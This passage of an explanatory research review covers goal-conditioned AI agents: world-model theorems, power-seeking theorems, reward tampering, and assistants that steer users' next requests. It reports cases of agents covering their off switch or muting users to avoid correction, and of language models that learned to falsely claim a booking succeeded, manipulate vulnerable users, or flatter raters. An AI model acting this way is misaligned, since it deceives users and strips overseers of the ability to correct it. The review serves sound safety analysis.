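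The changes that reinforcement learning makes can also be superficial. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked models' internal features during training on mathematics. The training mainly made the models produce certain formatting more often, such as breaks between steps and markers around the answer. This is very different from giving them a new persistent goal, though mathematics problems rarely force a model to choose between satisfying the grader and helping the user.

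Developers can use the same kind of training to strengthen the behaviour they want. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations from fields including health and education. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour. The gains extended to fields outside the training data and persisted when people tried to persuade the models to behave differently.

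Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because they had less room to improve or needed better training data.

If traits spread by selection, as the Price equation describes, a developer would hope to see this result, because a grader that rewards honesty in many different settings makes honesty the strategy that carries over. A reward-seeker could produce some of the same gains by learning that graders reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues' method can test for this by teaching copies of the improved model that its grader no longer rewards honesty, then counting how many promises they break.

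## Two theorems about agents that accept many goals

Unlike experiments on a single system, such as o3 or a robot arm, two theorems apply to whole classes of policies, whatever their architecture or training. The first shows that any policy that does well on enough multi-step goals must contain detailed knowledge of its environment. The second concerns actions that a policy takes for most of the goals it could have, and researchers disagree about what it implies for real systems.

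### Knowledge of the world inside a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that agents that reliably achieve long, varied goals must have an internal model of the world. For these agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need such a model because the world is its own best model.

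The environment has a finite number of states and no reward function, and the agent can get from any state to any other. After action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal and picks its actions without randomness.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is an ordered sequence of these, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also include alternatives joined by "or". In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

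The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy succeeds)

If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem states that for n greater than 1, such a policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

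|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.7 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. At δ = 0.9, the bound is also about 0.05 at depth 2,001, so even an agent that mostly fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.014 even for a perfect agent, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent has learned that the event can happen.

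#### Reading a probability from the first move

Suppose that the floor of the five-cell corridor is slippery. A step right from cell 3 reaches cell 4 with probability 0.7, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. A researcher who does not know this number puts the agent in cell 1 and gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- move right first, then make ten attempts to step right from cell 3, of which at most k succeed
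- move left first, then make ten attempts to step right from cell 3, of which more than k succeed

The first move commits the agent to one alternative. After that, it can only keep returning to cell 3 and trying, and it cannot influence how many attempts succeed. A good agent therefore starts with the move for the more likely alternative.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
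|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Left |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Left |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Right |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Right |

The researcher raises k one step at a time and records the first value, k*, at which the agent moves right. Here k* is 7, so the estimate is (k* − ½)/10 = 0.65, which is 0.05 too low. More attempts would give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model.

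An agent with δ = 0.2 would have to switch at the same place, because moving left at k = 7 would succeed only 38% of the time, and the agent needs at least 80% of 62%, or 49%. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

The argument depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that a policy can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state without revealing anything about the probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is.

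#### The experiment

To test the method, the researchers randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps. A simplified version of the procedure then queried each agent and estimated the transition probabilities from its first actions.

| Maximum goal depth | Average error after 500 steps of experience | After 10,000 steps |
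|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them, but the estimates were still good on average. However, these agents had built an explicit model from their experience and used it to plan. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that querying an agent can recover what it has learned. It does not show that an agent trained without an explicit model develops one, and only the proof supports that claim here.

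#### Randomness, hidden states and single transitions

Many real policies choose their actions partly at random and with only partial information about their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. When the policy is partly random, the researcher looks for the value of k at which the more probable first move changes. This works only for δ below ½, because an agent with a failure rate of ½ could toss a coin every time. For example, with a true probability of 0.35, twenty attempts and δ = 0.2, the change can come at k = 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

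In the result for hidden states, the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without receiving any sign that it has done so. After an informed first move, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, because the agent will eventually reach every state and the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking time might make the result false.

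Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The corridor goal has to list all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures in ten attempts as alternatives. The new version needs only two sequences, such as "move right first and then succeed three times in a row, or move left first and then fail once". At a probability of 0.7, three successes have a 34% chance and one failure has a 30% chance, so a perfect agent moves right. If the goal requires four successes instead, the chance is 24% and the agent moves left. These two choices are enough to place the probability between 0.68 and 0.72.

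The theorem's premise is hard to meet because small weaknesses compound. An agent that achieves 95% of the best possible success rate on one sub-task achieves only about 8% of the best possible rate on a goal that requires that sub-task fifty times. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any imperfect agent that picks each action from its current state and goal, without randomness, will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal.

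They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, with goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. At depth 100, their bound on the error was 0.0067, compared with 0.053 from the original theorem. However, the researcher needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass.

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at places where the agent's knowledge had passed the test, and the agent consistently found near-optimal routes to them. It often got stuck in loops when it had to reach a pen and paper at places where its knowledge had failed the test.

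#### Knowledge without an end

The recovered model lists what each action leads to but, like Kaelbling's table of distances, does not rank destinations. The theorem therefore shows that knowledge persists in the policy from one supplied goal to the next. Richens and colleagues add that their proof does not show how the agent uses this knowledge, or whether it plans with it.

A perfect success rate does not rule out a persistent goal either. Suppose a corridor agent walks to cell 1 before starting any task, whenever the detour would not lower its chance of success. Its failure rate is 0 because "eventually" sets no deadline. The questions about the slippery floor would also get the same answers, so the habit would be visible only in the agent's routes.

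The agent's knowledge does affect how much it could do with such a goal. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model is enough, in principle, to find a good policy for any well-defined objective, including one that no user supplied.

### Actions that suit most goals

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things, such as survival and resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, formalized part of this idea. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals and proves that in certain environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that stays alive and keeps options open.

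Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions.

Their first example is a simplified moment from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order.

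| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, simply because more outcomes lie on that side.

The imbalance grows with the number of outcomes. Suppose a delivery robot stands between two one-way doors. The left one leads to a cupboard where a timer switches the robot off, and the right one leads to the kitchen, the mail room or the laboratory. Four different values can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Each outcome has the highest value in 6 of them, so a robot that maximises value goes left in 6 cases and right in 18.

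#### What retargetable means

Let θ be the setting that directs a decision procedure, such as a list of values for the outcomes. Let p(B | θ) be the probability that the procedure leads to an outcome in set B. The procedure is retargetable from set A to set B if a single rearrangement turns every θ that favours A into one that favours B. For the robot, swapping the values of "off" and "kitchen" does this.

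If n different rearrangements work, and none of them produces the same setting as another, Turner and Tadepalli prove that among all the rearranged versions of any θ,

number that favour B ≥ n × number that favour A

The robot has three such rearrangements, one for each room, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6. The proof is a counting argument in which each setting that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two settings share a partner.

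The proof does not require the procedure to pursue anything. A dial with six positions is retargetable even if only the first position sends Pac-Man to the ghost. A program that ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random is also retargetable, but a program that always picks the ghost is not. In this theorem, a "tendency to seek power" means that most settings lead to the larger set of outcomes, which is a much weaker claim than the phrase usually implies.

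Ability still matters, as Turner and Tadepalli show with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose the designer rewards an agent for the items it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If the key is worth more than the sword, an agent may stay in the first room. If the designer swaps the two values, an agent that can find the sword will leave. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the room, so swapping the values could not make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far better and should respond to many more settings of the item values.

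The researchers speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want algorithms that can learn many different tasks. In 2022 they said reinforcement learning agents were not dangerous because the agents could not yet learn the complex behaviour needed to resist being switched off. That explanation has become weaker, since the language-model agents that beat Minecraft in 2026 worked towards one instruction for more than a day.

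### Supplied goals as settings

In most of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the setting is a reward function used in training, so retargeting an agent means training it again. A goal-conditioned policy instead receives its setting as an input. The robot takes the right door when told to go to the kitchen and the left door when told to switch itself off. Any policy that follows its goals well is retargetable in this way, but a robot that has learned to ignore its instructions is not.

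The robot therefore avoids the cupboard for three of its four possible goals. In each case it is following the goal it was given, and it enters the cupboard when asked to. An observer might suspect that it has a persistent goal of staying switched on, but an agent can repeat a behaviour across tasks without any goal carrying over between them.

#### Which goals count as most

When each goal is a single state, the theorem's "most" means most of the possible goal states. Rearranging a reward of 1 for one state just moves that reward to another state, so the rearranged versions of one goal are all the single-state goals, each counted once. Users, however, request some goals more often than others. How often the robot goes through each door therefore depends on the total probability of the goals behind it, not on how many there are. If half of users' requests are for the robot to switch itself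 off for the night, it goes left half the time.

Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which includes both papers, emphasises that the proportion of settings that favour power rises with the amount of power at stake. With 99 places behind the right door, 99 goals in 100 favour that door. But a building has thousands of possible end positions that nobody would ever request. If users only ever name three of those 99 places and the cupboard, the other 96 have no effect on what the robot does.

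#### What a short task leaves to gain

Staying switched on is useful to the robot only while it still has something to do. If its task ends when it reaches the kitchen, and training gave no reward for anything afterwards, switching it off at that point does not lower its total reward.

The robot does lose value if it is interrupted before it reaches its goal. Suppose the kitchen is three steps away, the discount factor is 0.9, and somebody switches the robot off on the way with probability q. The robot can prevent this by spending two extra steps covering its switch. The direct route has a value of (1 − q) × 0.9³, and covering the switch first has a value of 0.9⁵, so covering it is better once q exceeds 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.02.

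Even a robot with a proper termination condition can have a reason to resist being switched off mid-task. A policy would learn to resist shutdown only if its training included interruptions and a switch it could cover, or if it generalised from something similar.

A bigger bid for power takes longer, so it loses more of the task's value. At a discount factor of 0.99, a detour of 50 steps loses about 39% of that value, so it can be worthwhile only if the direct route fails more than 39% of the time. That is unlikely for an ordinary delivery. For a very hard task, such as proving a difficult theorem by a deadline, the direct route may well fail that often, and extra computers or time would help. Drexler's bounds on resources as well as time would therefore matter most for hard tasks.

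Designers can also penalise gains in power. In the dissertation, Turner proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. Unlike Krakovna and colleagues' bonus for keeping other goals within reach, this penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so it could penalise the robot for covering the switch. The method produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules create changing patterns of cells.

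### Does the count predict behaviour?

Turner and Tadepalli say their result does not apply, or is not a concern, when an AI system shares human interests, is not retargetable, or is retargetable only in its choice of immediate actions and not in its final outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises broader objections to the earlier theorem about optimal policies and expects many of them to apply to its extensions.

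One objection is that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful for the agent's goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank, because other values, such as fairness and concern for others, weigh against it. An argument that AI will cause catastrophe would have to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that they would accept that result to achieve their goals.

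The comparison works better for some policies than others. The robot arm that broke a glass had no other values constraining it. BFM-Zero has built-in penalties for unsafe movements, and a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people find acceptable. Thorstad's objection is strongest for systems with such constraints and weakest for a policy that maximises a single narrow reward.

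Another objection concerns how to count outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

In the cupboard example, if the timer can leave the robot in any of ten standby modes, there are ten outcomes behind the left door and three behind the right. The robot then goes left for 10/13, or 77%, of the possible rearrangements, though nothing important about the cupboard has changed. One reply is that a sensible agent would value all ten modes about equally. Thorstad agrees, but then the number of outcomes is no longer a good guide to behaviour, and the same doubt applies to the original count of one against three.

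Thorstad also argues that rearrangements reveal little about any particular agent. If a robot values being off most, it goes left, and the 18 other arrangements that would have sent it right do not affect its choice. They would matter if a slight change in training could have produced any of them, but the theorem does not show that it could.

Even if agents do prefer to keep their options open, that preference might not threaten people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that highly capable agents may tend to have this preference. Gallow argues that disempowering humans could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

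#### A more general argument

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. Tarsney grants that the existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions, such as a discounted sum of rewards, and tries to do without them. The agent maximises expected utility, and an observer knows nothing about its final goals. Tarsney represents this ignorance by treating every rearrangement of the agent's utilities as equally likely.

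Power here means a wider set of achievable results, where a result is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one option allows every result another allows, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first option. If that option allows improvement in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small risk to get it.

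This definition avoids the problem with Dreamland in many cases. An agent that stays switched on can usually do nothing or switch itself off later, so its options include roughly what it would get by being switched off now, however many standby modes there are. The robot's one-way doors are different, because going right rules out the cupboard for good.

Tarsney shows that this difficulty is common. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option offers everything the other does. If the left door leads to the kitchen or the mail room and the right door to the laboratory or the cupboard, an observer who knows nothing about the robot's goals cannot predict which door it will choose. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is a convergent tendency in a real but limited sense. It predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because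 that would give the agent access to almost anything the alternatives offer.

The assumption of ignorance fits supplied goals poorly, because the user knows the goal and can often work out which actions it favours. It fits an unintended end in the weights better, since developers may not know that the end exists. Even then, they know that training favours ends that score well on its tasks, such as pleasing a grader, and there is little reason to expect every rearrangement to be equally likely.

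## Agents that can influence their next goal

In standard goal-conditioned training, a program draws the goals at random, so the agent's behaviour does not affect which goal comes next. However, what a deployed assistant does for a user can change what the user asks for next.

P(g′ | s, a, g) is the probability that the next goal is g′ after the agent takes action a in state s with goal g. When a real user sets the goals, this probability can depend on a. Whether the policy learns to exploit that dependence is largely determined by how far ahead training counts rewards.

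### One extra step

Suppose a user gives an assistant either hard requests, such as finding a bug, which take 10 steps each, or easy ones, such as reformatting a table, which take 2. During any task, the assistant can take one extra step to suggest an easy follow-up. The user's next request is easy if the assistant does this and hard otherwise.

If the score covers only the current task, the extra step only lowers it. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing on the eleventh step instead of the tenth lowers the score from 0.9⁹ = 0.387 to 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349.

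Now suppose the score is the number of tasks the assistant completes in 100 steps. Without suggestions it completes 10. With them, the first task takes 11 steps and each later one takes 3, including the next suggestion, so it completes 31. (If the first request is also easy, it completes 33.)

| What the score covers | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Current task, discounted | 0.387 | 0.349 |
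| Tasks completed in 12 steps | 1 | 1 |
| Tasks completed in 13 steps | 1 | 2 |
| Tasks completed in 100 steps | 10 | 31 |

An agent scores higher by steering the user once the score covers at least 13 steps. Over 100 steps, the highest-scoring policy finds one bug and reformats thirty tables. Without steering, the agent would have found ten bugs for the same user.

In the training code, the two ways of scoring can differ by a single term. Let d be 1 if a step ends the task and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is then

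Per task: Q(s, a, g) = E[ r + γ(1 − d) V(s′, g) ]

Whole stream: Q(s, a, g) = E[ r + γ V(s′, g′) ], with g′ drawn from P(g′ | s, a, g)

The first formula excludes all value after the task ends. LEO's pseudo-terminations did this in Craftax, where the agent's past achievements affected which goals the program could choose next. The second formula credits the value of the next goal to the actions that led to it. The goal can be treated as part of the state, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning in which the agent's actions can influence the user's next request.

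A designer could keep the longer window and give more points for hard tasks. In this example, a hard task must be worth more than 3.3 easy ones to remove the agent's incentive to steer users toward easy tasks. The right weight depends on how long each kind of task takes and how users respond to suggestions, and the designer may know neither.

### Judging the future by the current goal

A goal can also change while the agent is still pursuing it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses agents that can influence their own reward function. The function may be a program on a nearby computer, or the user may update it from time to time. An agent tampers with its reward function when its influence breaks the conditions under which the designers expected the function to match their intentions.

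In one example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. On two other squares, the agent can reverse the reward for rocks or for diamonds.

An ordinary agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. Its best plan is to make both rocks and diamonds count as positive and then collect both. Everitt and colleagues examine a remedy that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed. At time k, the agent judges every future state by the reward function it has now:

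Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

A future change in the reward function can't raise this total directly, but it can affect the total by changing what the agent does later. An agent that plans for this effect avoids the user, because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will always guide its actions has no reason to avoid the user or to change the rewards. It passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

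The same difference appears if the assistant can prevent an interruption, as the robot could by covering its switch. Suppose the user has a 0.3 probability of cancelling a 10-step task halfway through and asking for something else, unless the assistant spends one step muting the user's messages.

| How the assistant plans | Value of carrying on | Value of muting the user first |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for a change of goal | 0.7 × 0.387 = 0.271 | 0.349 |
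| Assumes the goal will last | 0.387 | 0.349 |

Success in both rows means fulfilling the original request, but only the first assistant mutes the user. If training instead scored success by whichever request was in force, spending one step to talk the user into a 2-step task would be worth 0.9² = 0.81, more than twice the value of doing the original task.

A policy trained with each goal fixed for the whole episode resembles the assistant in the second row, since its values are learned as if the goal will last. Changing goals mid-task during training could make the policy more adaptable, but it could also teach either of the two bad habits, depending on which goal the score uses. The learning algorithm may matter too. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes of objective, while some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions the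 agent actually takes next, may account for them.

Their result for agents that ignore such changes relies on the assumptions that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if others can inspect the reward function, because an agent might then change the function to persuade them that it will cooperate.

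The paper also considers agents that treat the user's instructions as evidence about what the user really wants. These agents can plan for corrections without resisting them. They have an incentive to gather more evidence, which is usually helpful but could lead them to interrogate the user forcefully. They may also ignore a correction that they wrongly judge to be uninformative.

None of this stops an agent from giving the reward function false information about the state of the world. For example, a self-driving car could find a bug that makes its GPS report that it has arrived, and stop driving. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about where it is instead of on the latest sensor reading. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

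### When the user's preferences change

The user who accepts an easy follow-up might be perfectly happy with it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose judgement should count when an AI system can change what a person wants. Their model has the transition

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where θ is everything about the person that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has the same form as P(g′ | s, a, g), but it also covers the next state and concerns the person's standards instead of a single request.

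In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If each step's score is Bob's rating at the time, influencing him is the best policy whenever the total covers more than two steps, even though the original Bob would never have wanted to see this material.

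The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose standards score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can stop the person from changing their mind |
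| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Limits ability and still permits some harmful influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
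| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

Counting the assistant's completed tasks over 100 steps is a real-time objective, because each task counts if it meets the user's request at the time. Under an initial-reward objective that counted only the hard tasks the user originally wanted, the assistant would score 10 points without steering and 1 with it. This objective would still count only those tasks even if the user had genuinely lost interest in bugs.

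Judging an assistant's actions by a person's initial preferences does not always protect that person, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life he ends up with.

#### How far ahead the score should look

Scoring each task separately resembles the myopic objective. A shorter window rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time for the benefits of influence to outweigh its drawbacks. For one class of models, in which a single action permanently changes the person's standards, Carroll and colleagues prove that influence is optimal over a long enough window if it leads to a higher average reward in the long run. The assistant's suggestions are not permanent, but steering is also optimal over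 a long enough window in that example, because the assistant completes one task every three steps with steering and one every ten without.

An agent with a short planning window can also fail to account for the later harm its influence causes. For example, clickbait gets more engagement now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A recommender that plans one step ahead always chooses clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead may avoid it.

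Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Current practice often leaves this unresolved. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants still treat the preferences they currently infer as a fixed target. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring and governing the influence itself.

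### Incentives that return through an outer loop

Even when a designer scores each step or task separately, other parts of the training process can reward long-term influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
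|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. Like the assistant's extra step, cooperating is worse now but improves the next situation. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so that only the current reward counted, and wanted the agent to defect.

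With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. It periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of agents from the top fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's learning rule was unchanged, but agents that happened to cooperate did better over time, so population-based training copied them.

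Something similar could happen to the assistant. A developer might train twenty versions with per-task scoring and keep whichever completed the most requests in a month. If one version had learned to suggest easy follow-ups, it would complete far more requests than the others, and the developer would keep it.

Cooperation also appeared when the outer loop acted after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues think the loop was also affected by a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so cooperating agents tend to be in the better situation. The same error occurred in Q-learning without an outer loop. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

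The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20% with a small population and very short intervals.

Context swapping worked less well in a simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article always increased interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training selected recommenders for how accurately they predicted clicks. Accuracy improved faster, but the mix of users also changed faster, and their interests changed faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, these recommenders caused more change than equally accurate ordinary ones. Context swapping did not solve the problem.

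### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to get good ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

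The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which avoided a bad rating by changing the user's goal. These conversations had only two turns, but the user's goal could still change before the rating, so steering did not require a long scoring window.

In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and behave well with the rest. Training over as many as ten steps did not clearly increase the harm, but this training was unstable, so a better algorithm might give a different result. The simulated users were also more easily swayed than many real people would be.

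Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot at Meta partly on a prediction of whether a response would get a heart reaction. They tested three versions with real users, on at least a million prompts each. The version that gave the most weight to hearts got 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight. Its share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

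Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The score covered one response at a time, so the model had no incentive to reduce later requests. Ending conversations early and asking fewer questions probably affected later requests anyway. Per-task scoring removes a reason for an agent to influence its next goal, but the agent can still influence it as a side effect.

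Developers may also choose signals that lengthen the period over which a response is scored. Han and colleagues list a user's return the next day as another possible signal, and suggest optimising for retention in future. A model that is rewarded when users come back has an incentive to affect later requests, even if each response is scored separately.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on how users respond to its previous outputs. In one experiment, the model adapted to three preferences in turn while learning continuously over 1,500 interactions. The method makes personalisation easy, but it treats the user's next message as both a new request and evidence about the last answer. This could reward a model for prompting replies that count as approval, although the experiment tested only whether the model adapted to preferences and not whether it steered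 users' replies.

#### Choosing which version to release

Release decisions can also act as an outer loop. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because a small group of users had liked it in a trial.

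Such trials also measure usage patterns, which can reflect many conversations. A single release decision selects much less strongly than the repeated copying in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, but a company makes many such decisions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Short-term ratings have a known weakness, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave thumbs-up at above-average rates to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A longer window could reveal the harm done by flattery, as it does with clickbait, but it would also reward influence that takes longer to work. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), which describes training on simulated engagement to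 improve long-term satisfaction, acknowledges that others could use simulated rewards to encourage addictive behaviour.

### What keeps a policy indifferent to its next goal

The training objective gives the agent no incentive to steer towards easier requests if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that the agent's actions do not affect which goal comes next. This is true when a program draws the goals at random, but usually false when the agent learns from real users. The second is that the agent is scored only until the task ends, and on the whole task by the goal the user supplied at the start. The agent must also plan as if its present goal will last if it is to have no reason to block a change of goal.

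The second assumption must hold throughout development. The grader must not use later requests or return visits, and developers must not choose between versions by measures that reward steering across tasks. Even then, a learner can wrongly credit its current action with the effects of its past ones, as the Q-learning result shows. Giving the agent a different user for each training task would help to prevent this, much as context swapping did.

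The drawback of scoring each task separately is that it also gives no credit for useful preparation. An assistant that uses a step to document its work, so that the next bug is easier to find, scores no better than one that steers its user towards reformatting tables. *MONA* (2025) partly solves this by training the agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, without counting the later rewards themselves. The overseer can then give credit for the documentation but not for the steering.

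These conditions concern what training rewards, but the trained network may have learned something else. A model that seeks high scores in general, as the late versions of o3 did in some tests, might steer users towards requests that are easy to score well on if it believed those later scores would count.

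## The proposal to build advanced AI as a goal-conditioned policy

Much early writing on AI risk assumed that a superintelligent system would maximise a single utility function (a rule that gives every possible outcome a number) over the distant future. In January 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah listed several alternatives in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, including a "goal-conditioned policy with common sense". People would tell this system what to do in ordinary language, and it would act on what they meant.

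The proposal describes how a system should behave but not how to train it. Shah claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule out such a system, not that he knew how to build one.

### Must an intelligent system maximise something?

The usual reason for expecting a maximiser is a family of results called coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred drink. Starting with juice, they pay to switch to coffee, then tea, then juice again, and are three pence poorer with the same drink. An agent that never loses out in this way acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

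Shah accepts that this constrains an agent that has preferences, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system must have preferences. A program can act in a certain way simply because its developers wrote it to. This is a conceptual point, so no experiment on a trained system could disprove it.

Shah still thought a superintelligent system would probably be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. That is a prediction about what developers will build, and they could choose differently if an alternative worked well enough.

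### What common sense adds

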